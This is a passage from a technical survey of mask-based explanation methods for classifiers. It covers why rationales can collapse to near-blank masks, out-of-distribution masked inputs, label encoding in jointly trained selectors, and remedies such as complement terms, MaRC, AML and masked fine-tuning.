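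The gains in comprehensiveness are weaker evidence than they appear. The method chooses the length at which removing the selected tokens changes the output most, and comprehensiveness measures nearly the same thing. The only difference is that the search compares whole output distributions, while comprehensiveness uses the probability of the predicted class. The loss in sufficiency is more informative because the method does not optimise sufficiency. This loss suggests that some of the tokens the search dropped supported the prediction.

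Removal has an advantage when evidence is redundant, as "superb" and "wonderful" may be in the film review. Hiding both words changes the output far more than hiding one, so the search would continue until it had hidden at least two tokens. An explainer that only has to preserve the output could keep just one of them.

The limit N still matters, especially for short texts. Chrysostomou and Aletras give the example "It's just incredibly dull." With a fixed length of 20%, the explanation contains only "incredibly", which could just as well describe a good film. With the limit raised to 40%, their method selects "incredibly dull".

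## How can an almost blank input still give the same prediction?

A rationale can end up almost empty for two reasons. The penalty may outweigh the fidelity term, so the explainer hides tokens even though the model's output moves far from the original. Or the nearly blank input may already reproduce the original output, so revealing more tokens can't bring the output any closer. Lowering the penalty weight can help only in the first case.

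Suppose a second classifier gave the film review the same 0.97 probability of "positive" when it received only the word "the". With a penalty of w per token, that mask would have a loss of w, and the six-token rationale would have a loss of 0.03 + 6w. The one-word mask is better at every w, including zero, and would pass any fidelity limit. If running the model on the masked input shows a large divergence from the original prediction, the penalty is probably why the mask hides so much. A divergence near zero means that the model gives the original answer to an almost blank input, which can happen in several ways.

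### The model's default class

A classifier returns probabilities for any input, including a blank one. The class it gives the highest probability on a blank input is its default. When it assigns a real input to that class with similar confidence, a mask that hides the whole input produces almost no divergence from the original prediction.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, allowed for this in their search for sufficient input subsets. Such a subset is a minimal set of tokens or pixels that keeps the model's score for a decision at or above a threshold τ while a mask replaces everything else. The search has three steps:

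1. Mask the feature whose loss lowers the score least, and repeat until nothing is left.
2. Restore features in reverse order until the score reaches τ. These features form the subset.
3. Mask that subset and search the remaining features for another one, until they can no longer reach τ.

Working backwards helps when words interact. In "not good", the search starts with both words visible, so it avoids the barrier that stops a search starting from the blank mask. The third step can also reveal redundant evidence. In one beer review, the search found three separate subsets that were each enough for a positive aroma prediction.

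If the fully masked input already reaches τ, the search returns no subset. Carter and colleagues argue that the model would probably make the same decision for a vast number of inputs, so it is hard to say what in this one is responsible. The hypothetical film classifier gives a blank input a 0.52 probability of "positive", which reaches a threshold of 0.5 but not 0.7.

Reporting that no explanation exists is safer than presenting an empty rationale, because the model may have used words whose effects cancel. For example, a model's log-odds for "positive" might be −2, plus 3 if the review contains "superb" and minus 3 if it contains "drags". A review with both words gets −2, the same as a blank input, so masking the whole review leaves the prediction unchanged, with zero divergence. But deleting only "drags" would raise the probability of "positive" from 12% to 73%.

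The default prediction also depends on the replacement value. Carter and colleagues replaced hidden features with their average over the data, because replacing them with zeros affected predictions more. A learned replacement vector can even change the default to match the prediction being explained, as in the single-sentence variant of DiffMask.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A model trained only on complete texts has learned nothing about texts with most of their words missing, but it still produces an output for them, often a confident one.

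*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) shows how much of an input can be removed without changing a model's prediction. Its method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to the model's confidence in its original prediction, stopping before the prediction changes. It estimates each word's importance from gradients and uses a beam search, which follows several deletion paths at once, to look for the shortest remaining input.

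"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" tested three tasks: answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), answering questions about an image (VQA), and deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). The experiments shortened only the question or the second sentence. The passage, image or first sentence stayed complete, so the whole input was never close to blank.

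One SQuAD question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction cut it to "did", and the model still gave the right answer, while its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, input reduction left 2.27 words on SQuAD, 2.30 on VQA and 1.50 on SNLI.

For each task, Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. The model's answers to the reduced versions were the same by construction, but people did much worse on most of them:

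| Task | Human score, full text | Human score, reduced text |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| SNLI, "follows" | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, "contradicts" | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| SNLI, "neither" | 55.4 | 52.7 |

When the workers compared each reduced text with a random selection of the same length, they preferred the reduced text only 42% to 62% of the time.

In one example, the original question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl ?", and the passage gave practice sites for two teams. The method deleted "Broncos" first. After that, nobody could tell which team the question was about, but the model's confidence stayed near 0.9 for several more deletions.

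Feng and colleagues attribute these predictions to overconfidence. Standard training rewards models for confident answers to real examples but not for uncertainty on meaningless ones. Overfitting late in training is an unlikely explanation, because SQuAD models saved after earlier epochs gave similar results.

Trying many masks also makes a match more likely. Suppose a ten-class model responded at random to very short inputs, so that each one had an independent 10% chance of getting the original class. There would be an 83% chance that at least one of the 17 one-word versions of the film review matched. Among the 136 two-word versions, a match would be almost certain. Real outputs are not independent, but an explainer that tries many masks can still find one that keeps very little of the input and gives the original class, even if the model's response to it is meaningless.

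How unusual the input is for the model depends partly on what replaces the removed tokens. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five replacement methods on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They trained ten copies of each model on SNLI and on film-review sentiment (SST-2), then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. They removed the same tokens for every method, so differences in accuracy had to come from the replacement rather than from which words were removed.

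| Method | What happens to a hidden token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | other positions cannot read from it | one of the two best |
| Mask token | a special token takes its place | one of the two best |
| Slice out | the text becomes shorter | up to 4.7 points below attention mask |
| Zero vector | its embedding becomes all zeros | up to 10.5 points below mask token |
| Marginalise | a language model fills the gap, and predictions are averaged over the fillings | often more than 10 points below the best |

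The last result is surprising, since filled-in texts should look the most natural. This may be because a plausible filling can change the meaning, for instance by replacing "superb" with "dull". For models with ordinary training, Hase and colleagues recommend the attention mask or the mask token. They prefer to also train the model on masked inputs, which improved accuracy on such inputs by up to 22.9 points. They did not test learned replacement vectors like DiffMask's.

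Even the better replacements can leave explanations hard to interpret. Hase and colleagues imagine someone who trains BERT to classify single words by sentiment and then explains its predictions by replacing words with the mask token. Each explanation compares the model's output for a word with its output for the mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment data. The output for the mask token depends largely on the model's starting weights, random seed and training settings. Users expect the explanation to reflect what the model learned about sentiment, but much of it would not.

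### Traces of hidden tokens

A mask that dims every token can look blank to a reader while the model still receives a trace of each token, as Berman and colleagues' rounding result suggests. If the replacement is a zero vector and the model's first layer rescales the traces to full strength, an L1 penalty of any weight favours such a mask.

On the 17-token film review, setting every mask value to 0.01 adds 0.17λ to the loss and leaves the output unchanged, while the six-token rationale has a loss of 0.03 + 6λ. Raising λ only makes the mask values smaller.

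Noise can obscure these traces. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) adds it in a jointly trained system by blending each feature with a random draw from that feature's values in the dataset. At a mask value of 0.05, a fixed replacement leaves a small but clean signal, whereas a random one adds noise with 361 times the signal's variance, because (0.95 / 0.05)² = 361. The method suits numerical features better than words, since random words could turn a review into nonsense unlike anything a frozen model was trained on.

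Hase and colleagues avoid graded masks. Even when their search uses gradients, it runs the model on masks of zeros and ones, because the final explanation must have that form. Users of other explainers can round the mask to zeros and ones and run the model again to check that the prediction stays the same.

### When the choice of tokens gives away the label

In trivial-pattern encoding, the selector's choice of tokens matters more than the tokens themselves. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives a toy example with two labels, in which the selector shows only the first word of a text for one label and only the last word for the other. For the film review, the rationale would be "The" if the label were negative and the final full stop if it were positive. A predictor trained alongside the selector can learn this code and classify every text correctly. The rationale is short and sufficient,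 but it doesn't explain why the text has that label.

The trick can be detected from the words outside the rationale, because they still contain all the real evidence. The paper therefore requires comprehensiveness as well as sufficiency.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the objective for training a selector and predictor jointly can favour masks that encode the label. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. The selector determines the class and shows the feature assigned to it, and the predictor recovers the class from that feature's position. Selecting more features increases the penalty and cannot improve the prediction.

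Jethani and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. The L2X method, limited to one pixel per image, classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model that received the whole image. To test whether the selected pixels themselves contained enough information to identify the digit, they built EVAL-X, a separate predictor that trains on randomly masked images and so cannot learn the selector's code.

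| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

REAL-X is designed to stop the selector from encoding the prediction in its choice of features. Its predictor trains on inputs in which each feature is visible with probability one half, independently of the selector. The selector then learns to choose features that help this predictor, but the predictor never adapts to the selector's choices. BASE-X uses similar optimisation but trains the selector and predictor jointly, so comparing it with REAL-X suggests that separate training made the difference. BASE-X also marked some images of 1s and 7s by selecting very few pixels or none, so even an empty selection can help encode the prediction.

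On chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked the methods by whether the visible regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. Over 50 images, REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other methods had averages from 2.29 to 3.57.

Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. In three artificial tasks, the sign of one variable determined which formula produced the label. REAL-X selected that variable every time, while the other methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. The other methods' predictors could infer the sign from which other variables were selected.

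The remedy has limits. EVAL-X is trained on masks that keep about 392 of the 784 pixels, so an input with one visible pixel is still unlike the inputs it was trained on. This makes the exact figure of 11.4% less certain, though one pixel clearly can't identify a digit 96% of the time. Ellinson and colleagues point out that the number of possible subsets a predictor like REAL-X's must handle grows exponentially with the number of features. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) prove in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* that EVAL-X does not reliably rank explanations without encoding above those with it. They also used their own score to find encoding in explanations that language models produced for the sentiment of film reviews.

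In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) argue that Jethani and colleagues' remedy does not fix the underlying problem. They show that an explainer avoids the problem exactly when the probability of a selection depends only on the values of the features it shows. If changing a hidden word would change the selection, the selection reveals something about that word. Most explainers read the whole text before choosing, so they are not guaranteed to meet this condition.

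### Why encoding is harder with a frozen model

A code in the explainer's selections works only if the predictor can decode it. A predictor trained jointly with the explainer can learn any code that lowers the loss, but a frozen model was never trained on those selections, so it has had no chance to learn one.

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a selector to keep 10% of each beer review, with no incentive to choose useful words. A new predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews scored about 58% on the same fragments in a two-class task. The predictor trained on fragments did much worse on new reviews, so it had probably memorised accidental patterns rather than learned a general code. The full-text predictor could not use those patterns.

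A small example from Oosterhuis and colleagues shows what a frozen model does and does not rule out. Two independent features are each 0 or 1, and the label is their sum. They give a code that lets a cooperating predictor recover every label from 0.75 visible features on average. Now suppose instead that a frozen model adds the two features, and that hidden features become zero:

| Features | Sum | Code shows | Frozen model's output | Showing only the ones | Frozen model's output |
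|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | first | 1 | both | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | second | 1 | second | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | second | 0 | first | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The original code fails on two of the four inputs because the frozen model cannot decode it. But an explainer that shows only the ones preserves every output while showing one feature on average. For the input (0, 0), it returns an empty rationale even though the model added both zeros. Hidden features are replaced with zero, which is also a real input value, so hiding a zero changes nothing. A similar problem can arise in text if the model treats a blank position like a meaningful word or like the absence of one.

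Ellinson and colleagues describe a related case in which ice cream sells only at 25°C or above. A jointly trained system could hide the temperature on every warm day, and its predictor would learn that a replacement value of 0 means "warm". A frozen model would treat 0 as freezing, so hiding the temperature on warm days would change its prediction. But the explainer could still hide the temperature on every cold day without changing the prediction of no sales.

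An explainer that knows the predicted class can also hide features that count against it. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that this can make the class look more likely than it is. In the film review, the explainer would show "superb" and hide "drags". The frozen model may also react to the pattern of blanks itself. An amortised explainer gets feedback from the model on thousands of masked texts and could learn which patterns push the output towards each class. Liu and colleagues' result suggests that this would be much harder than with a cooperating predictor, but they did not test an explainer searching for such patterns.

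### Does a tiny sufficient subset reveal a defect?

When a model gives the same prediction for a nearly blank input, some researchers conclude that it bases its decisions on the wrong features, while others conclude only that it behaves oddly on inputs it never normally receives.

The best case for a real defect comes from Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They use "overinterpretation" for a model that finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. On CIFAR-10, they used backward selection to keep 5% of each image's pixels and set the rest to zero. One of their networks, ResNet20, had these accuracies:

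| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| full | full | 92.5% |
| full | selected 5% | 92.5% |
| full | random 5% | 10.0% |
| selected 5% | selected 5% | 92.5% |
| random 5% | random 5% | 50.3% |

Four people who classified a sample of the selected pixels were right 19.2% of the time. The network cannot be succeeding by always choosing a default class, because that would score 10% on this ten-class dataset.

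The main argument comes from the fourth row, where new networks trained only on the selected pixels did well on images outside the training set. Carter and colleagues conclude that these pixels contain real regularities of the dataset. They report similar results on ImageNet, where a network trained on 10% of each image's pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for full images. The sufficient pixels were often near the image borders, and those for a traffic light were in the sky. Misclassified CIFAR-10 images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, which suggests that small subsets are linked to ordinary errors.

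The 2018 work on sufficient input subsets found that, across 422 datasets on where proteins bind to DNA, the subsets matched known binding patterns more closely than other methods' rationales did. Minimal subsets can therefore recover something a model has really learned.

The best opposing argument starts with Hase and colleagues' claim that random seeds and starting weights shape how a network responds to unfamiliar inputs. Carter and colleagues' results fit this well. One ResNet18 network classified its selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 with different starting weights scored 25.8% on the same pixels. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that the data contain many usable patterns and each network learns different ones, but arbitrary responses to sparse images would produce the same result.

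The retraining result may also have another explanation. Carter and colleagues chose the pixels using the first network's predicted class, so the pixels' positions may reveal that class to a new network. Jethani and colleagues raise this objection to ROAR, an evaluation method that retrains in the same way. The positions of random pixels contain no information about the class, so the 50.3% accuracy on them, far above what people achieved with selected pixels, shows that sparse pixels do contain signals that people miss. The other 42 points of accuracy on the selected pixels could come from better-chosen pixels, from positions that reveal the class, or from both. Even if the pixels contain a real signal, the original network may not have relied on it when the whole image was visible.

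For text, the evidence is mixed even on a single dataset. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI examples to a model with a different architecture, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. The examples included 50 from each of three classes, so a model that always gave the same answer would have matched about a third of the time. Random seeds can't easily explain this much agreement. It fits earlier findings that SNLI's second sentences contain clues to the label even without the first.

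Hase and colleagues found that tiny sufficient subsets on SNLI depend heavily on the model's unfamiliarity with masked inputs. With ordinary training, the model was on average 1.5 points more confident on the best of many random masks than on the full text. After training on masked inputs, it was 15.4 points less confident. On four other datasets, the extra training changed this gap by less than 5 points. That training produces a different model, so this comparison does not establish what the original model relied on.

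Feng and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They see the overconfidence as a real fault that matters in practice, because users sometimes type incomplete questions. But they say their reduced texts are more like adversarial examples, inputs altered to expose a model's errors, than explanations of the original prediction. This seems the most defensible reading for now, because a model that answers "did" confidently may still have used "Broncos" when given the full question.

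Editing the full question would test whether the model uses the team's name. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" changes the correct answer from Stanford University to the San Jose State practice facility, and the new question is as natural as the old one. If the model still answers "Stanford University", it has a defect that affects ordinary inputs. If it switches to the correct answer, the team's name mattered, and the reduced question was a misleading explanation.

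Two further tests would help interpret the image results. The first would give the same small subsets of pixels to networks that differ only in their random seed, since signals from the data should transfer between networks more often than quirks of training. The second would train another network on only the positions of the selected pixels, with every visible pixel set to the same colour. Any accuracy above the 10% expected by chance would then have to come from the choice of pixels.

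## What else can be added to the objective or the model?

Length targets and fidelity limits both depend only on the part of the input a mask leaves visible. A complement term also runs the model on the hidden part and penalises the mask if the model still makes its original prediction. Other options are to favour unbroken spans, train the model on masked text, or fill the gaps with sampled values. Of these additions, the complement term is the most effective against masks that hide almost everything, though a large enough sparsity penalty still outweighs it.

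### Complement terms

The complement of a rationale is everything outside it. For a blank rationale, that is the entire input, which contains all the evidence and reproduces the prediction exactly. A simple objective with a complement term is

L(S) = D(S) − D(rest) + w · |S|

where D(rest) measures how far the output on the hidden tokens is from the original output. A good rationale makes D(S) small and D(rest) large. For the film review at w = 0.1, assuming that hiding "the" changes nothing, the losses are:

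| Tokens kept | Probability of "positive" on the hidden part | Loss without the complement term | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 17 | 0.52 | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| the six-token rationale | 0.12 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| "the" | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| none | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With the complement term, the six-token rationale scores better than the blank mask at any w below 0.21, up from 0.07 without it, because removing those six tokens lowers the probability by 0.85. At w = 0.5 the blank mask still scores better.

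The complement term also removes the barrier in the "not good" example, where revealing either word alone increased the loss:

| Visible | D(S) | D(rest) | Loss without the complement term | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| "not" | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| "good" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| "not good" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.35 |

A search that starts from the blank mask can now reveal one word at a time and lower the loss at each step. Moving "not" into the rationale takes it out of a complete phrase, where its absence matters a lot. Closed Hard Concrete gates still pass no fidelity gradient, but the two gates no longer have to open together. With log α = −5, the gate for "not" opens in about one draw in 31, and both gates open together in about one in 960.

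Uniform dimming also scores badly. If every mask value is 0.05, the hidden part contains every token at 95% strength, so the model probably makes the same prediction from it.

Some blank masks that match the model's default class fail the test too. In the earlier example, "superb" and "drags" cancel out, so a blank input gives the same 88% probability of "negative" as the full review. Showing "drags" leaves "superb" in the hidden part, which lowers the probability of "negative" there to 27%. The mask that shows "drags" therefore scores better than the blank one at any w below 0.50. But "superb" stays hidden even though the model used it, because evidence against the prediction improves the score more when it is in the complement. A complement term therefore corrects only part of the hindsight bias.

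In Example 2, where 20 tokens contribute equally, the term doubles each token's gain, so the explainer keeps all 20 up to w = 0.06 instead of 0.03. Above 0.06, it still keeps none.

### One mask optimised for each text

Brinner and Zarrieß first published their post hoc method, MaRC, in July 2023. It optimises a new mask for each input and combines Fong and Vedaldi's preservation and deletion games in one objective:

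minimise −log p(visible part) + log p(hidden part) + Ω_λ + Ω_σ

Here p is the probability that the frozen model assigns to the class being explained. The first term rewards sufficiency and the second rewards comprehensiveness. Ω_λ is the square of the average mask value, multiplied by a weight. Ω_σ favours compact rationales, made of long spans instead of scattered words.

To produce such spans, MaRC gives each word i a strength wᵢ and a width σᵢ, and computes the mask value of word j as

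mⱼ = sigmoid( Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(−(i − j)² / σᵢ) )

A word with a high strength raises the mask values of its neighbours. Suppose one word has a strength of 4, all the others have −1, and every width is 2. That word gets a mask value of 0.92, its immediate neighbours get 0.63, and the words two positions away get 0.14. Ω_σ is minus the average logarithm of the widths, so it favours wide influence but still allows sharp boundaries.

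MaRC starts with strengths of 1.2 and widths of 2, which give words away from the edges a mask value of about 0.95, so nearly the whole text is visible when optimisation begins. At each step, it adds a little noise to the embeddings and sets a random 5% of mask values to 0 or 1. Brinner and Zarrieß also found that avoiding local optima required an optimiser with momentum, such as Adam.

They tested MaRC on a BERT classifier that labelled film reviews with 96.5% accuracy. On 200 reviews, they compared the masks with human annotations covering 31.4% of the words on average. The baselines included four common ways of scoring words:

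- Occlusion hides five tokens at a time and records the change in output.
- Integrated gradients adds up gradients on a path from a blank text to the full one.
- LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly masked texts.
- Shapley value sampling adds tokens in random orders and averages each one's effect.

In the results below, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are averages over 19 rationale lengths, from 5% to 95% of the words. Span F1 counts a human-marked span as found if a selected span overlaps enough of it.

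| Method | Token F1 | Span F1 | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| Integrated gradients, summed | 0.431 | 0.071 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.428 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |
| MaRC without the complement term | 0.396 | 0.123 | 0.052 | 0.304 |
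| MaRC without the sparsity term | 0.349 | 0.046 | 0.120 | 0.266 |
| MaRC without the width term | 0.447 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.535 |
| MaRC without noise | 0.454 | 0.139 | 0.034 | 0.487 |

Removing the complement term cut comprehensiveness by about two-fifths and also made sufficiency worse. Removing the sparsity term made the results even worse, probably because a mask that shows nearly everything cannot rank the words.

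These scores don't show whether any mask collapsed. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend only on the order of the mask values, so a nearly blank mask would score well if its tiny values were in the right order. For the F1 scores, a separate regression chose how many words to select. It was fitted to the human annotations of the other test reviews.

MaRC's advantage on faithfulness also varied between experiments. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, a later paper by the same two researchers, tested an updated version of MaRC on the film reviews. Its comprehensiveness was 0.478, lower than integrated gradients (0.484), occlusion (0.569), LIME (0.603) and Shapley value sampling (0.827). On abstracts from invasion biology, MaRC scored 0.459, which was higher than occlusion (0.352) and LIME (0.406) but not integrated gradients or Shapley value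 sampling.

The later paper also tested a network trained to predict MaRC's masks. Its comprehensiveness was higher than MaRC's on both datasets, at 0.652 for the film reviews and 0.503 for the abstracts. Its masks also matched human annotations of individual words better. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute this to less overfitting to single inputs, which fits the earlier evidence for amortised explainers. The network is much faster than MaRC, which takes two to three minutes per text on BERT.

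On 500 ImageNet photographs, MaRC had the best sufficiency of the methods tested on both a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer. The Vision Transformer often treated plain backgrounds as evidence for particular classes, so for that model MaRC replaced hidden pixels with a blurred copy of the photograph. For the convolutional network, it averaged the objective over black, white and mean-coloured backgrounds, which makes it harder for any one background to account for the prediction.

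### One network trained for both goals

Barkan, Toib and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Explainability via Attributive Masking Learning*, combine the same two goals in an amortised explainer, AML. The model being explained stays frozen. AML produces and scores a mask in four steps:

1. A separate attribution network reads the text and the model's predicted class probabilities, and gives each token a mask value a between 0 and 1.
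2. AML blends the hidden share of each token with a mask token's embedding. It also builds the inverse input, using 1 − a in place of a.
3. The frozen model runs on both versions.
4. The loss adds three weighted terms. Cross-entropy compares the masked output with the original, −log(1 − p) penalises a probability p for the original class on the inverse input, and the average of −log(1 − a) penalises the mask's size.

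MaRC and AML both favour a low p on the hidden part, but their complement terms behave differently near a blank mask. For the film review, leaving out the weights, the terms are:

| Mask | p on the hidden part | MaRC: log p | AML: −log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | 0.97 | −0.03 | 3.51 |
| all 17 tokens | 0.52 | −0.65 | 0.73 |
| the six-token rationale | 0.12 | −2.12 | 0.13 |
| a rationale that leaves p = 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 |

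For a two-class model, the slope with respect to the log-odds of the class is 1 − p for MaRC's term and p for AML's. At the blank mask, these slopes are 0.03 and 0.97. MaRC's complement term gives the blank mask a poor score but hardly any gradient away from it, so it matters that MaRC starts with an open mask. AML's term gives a strong gradient there, which fades once the model no longer predicts the class from the hidden part. MaRC's term still rewards small reductions in p at that point, which can lengthen the rationale. The self-training system in Brinner and Zarrieß's later paper avoids this by applying its complement loss only while p is above a set threshold.

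A drawback of AML's size penalty is that it discourages fully visible tokens, which may leave the mask faint. The penalty behaves like L1 near zero but rises steeply as a mask value approaches 1. A value of 0.5 adds 0.69, 0.9 adds 2.30 and 0.99 adds 4.61, each divided by the number of tokens. In early tests, Barkan and colleagues found that L1 performed about as well.

AML has two versions. The pretrained version trains the attribution network on about 1,000 examples and then explains a new text in one pass. The refined version continues training on the text being explained. Barkan and colleagues tested both on four datasets for sentiment and emotion, with three BERT-type models and two larger language models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The results for long film reviews from IMDB, with the top 20% of tokens as the rationale, include:

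| Method | Llama 2 sufficiency | Llama 2 comprehensiveness | Mistral sufficiency | Mistral comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML, refined | 0.001 | 0.203 | 0.026 | 0.284 |
| AML, pretrained | 0.108 | 0.134 | 0.101 | 0.185 |
| DeepLift, a gradient-based method | 0.238 | 0.138 | 0.284 | 0.075 |
| Language model asked to rank the tokens | 0.179 | 0.081 | 0.250 | 0.048 |

Refined AML led in most comparisons. One exception was BERT on short review sentences, where a search method called Solvex reached a comprehensiveness of 0.517, compared with AML's 0.467. On RoBERTa, refined AML took about 1.5 seconds per text and pretrained AML took about 0.01 seconds.

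AML had an advantage in these tests because Barkan and colleagues tuned its three loss weights separately for each dataset and metric, and during refinement kept the mask that scored best on the metric under test. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness figures therefore come from separately tuned explainers, and a single rationale may not achieve both. Agreement with human annotations is a fairer test because AML could not optimise it. Refined AML scored a macro F1 of 0.118 on this measure, compared with 0.102 for the better of the two competitors.

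The ablation, on an emotion classifier, showed a much smaller effect than MaRC's:

| Version | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Refined, full loss | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Refined, no complement term | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Refined, no preservation term | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Pretrained, full loss | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Pretrained, no complement term | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Pretrained, no preservation term | 0.09 | 0.59 |

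The test always selects the top 20% of tokens, so it can't show whether the masks become blank without the complement term. Barkan and colleagues kept the size penalty in this ablation.

AML is also less protected against hindsight bias than other amortised explainers, because its attribution network receives the model's prediction. The network could learn to show one piece of evidence for the predicted class and hide the rest of the input. The complement term discourages it from hiding further evidence for that class, but not from hiding evidence against it.

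### Smoothness terms

Smoothness terms discourage scattered selections, such as "superb" without the words around it. A common version, total variation, adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring mask values. For a mask of zeros and ones, this counts the switches between visible and hidden tokens. Blank and fully open masks both have no switches, so smoothness cannot prevent either extreme.

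A strong smoothness term can even cause a collapse. The six-token film rationale has two spans and four switches. Keeping the words between the spans gives one eight-token span, "acting is superb and the ending is wonderful", with two switches. Suppose those extra words leave D at 0.03, and let v be the penalty per switch. The losses, with the lowest in each column in bold, are:

| Mask | w = 0.01, v = 0 | w = 0.01, v = 0.02 | w = 0.01, v = 0.05 | w = 0.05, v = 0 | w = 0.05, v = 0.05 |
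|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| six tokens | **0.09** | 0.17 | 0.29 | **0.33** | 0.53 |
| eight tokens | 0.11 | **0.15** | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| all 17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | **0.17** | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| none | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.45** |

A little smoothing joins the two spans. More smoothing selects the whole text if the sparsity penalty per token is low and nothing if it is high. Brinner and Zarrieß observed the same pattern in jointly trained rationalisers, where increasing the weight on total variation quickly led to masks that selected every word or none.

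MaRC's width term has the same weakness. If every strength is strongly negative, the mask is blank, and larger widths improve the width term without revealing any of the input. Removing the term lowered MaRC's span F1 from 0.163 to 0.091 but slightly raised comprehensiveness, so the term's benefit was readability.

A smoothness penalty can still be worth adding for images. Suhail and colleagues found total variation necessary to avoid speckled noise in explanations. Sunger and colleagues add a smoothness penalty to their hard limit on mask size, but that penalty is zero for a blank mask, so it doesn't help prevent collapse.

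*RAW-Explainer*, a method for knowledge graphs, includes a connectivity term in its loss. A random walk from the query picks out a connected region, and the term rewards high mask values on edges inside that region and penalises them outside it. A blank mask gets no reward, so the term raises the mask values of some edges. However, the walk follows the current mask, so it can reinforce a poor selection.

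On one dataset, RAW-Explainer's explanations of 1,000 edges averaged 1.39 separate pieces, compared with 8.66 for PG-Explainer, which has no connectivity term. But a random walk without a learned mask was competitive with several learned explainers on two of the four datasets, so some of the benefit may come from selecting nearby, connected edges, whether or not the model relied on them. Because users choose the number of edges in advance, the final explanation would not look empty even if the mask had collapsed.

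### Discouraging identical masks

A term that penalises identical masks can discourage an explainer from returning a blank mask for every input. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) reports that, when such a term was removed, the model learned all-zero masks on a dataset of phishing websites and gave every feature an importance of zero for every sample. According to the paper, this is consistent with the model's sparsity and binary-mask losses, which both favour zeros when nothing penalises identical masks.

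This is a clear recent case of collapse, but the system explains its own predictions, so it is not a post hoc explainer. Without the diversity term, at least one version of the classifier also predicted the same class for every input, so the predictor may have failed along with the masks. The explanations still had a perfect stability score of 1.0, because the procedure always returns the same explanation for the same input. A diversity term doesn't prevent occasional blank masks if the other masks vary enough.

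### Training the model on masked text

Unlike complement terms, which change the objective, masked fine-tuning changes the model, so that inputs with missing tokens resemble those it was trained on. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, leave half of each training batch unmasked to preserve performance on unmasked text. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and replace that share of its tokens, chosen at random, with the mask token. They use both masked and unmasked copies of the validation data to decide when to stop training.

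They tested this on 16 classification datasets with two sizes of RoBERTa, using five random seeds. On average, masked fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on complete texts. On fully masked texts, where only the length remains, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than always guessing the most common class, while masked fine-tuning matched that baseline. In a statistical test on the model's internal embeddings, masked texts were consistently similar to the training data only after masked fine-tuning. The test used masks chosen by explanation methods as well as random ones, which matters because explainers do not hide tokens at random.

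Training took up to about twice as many epochs. On two artificial reasoning tasks, the larger model failed to converge in as many as three of five runs. The method also relies on the mask token that models such as RoBERTa learn during pretraining, so it does not apply directly to models that generate text from left to right.

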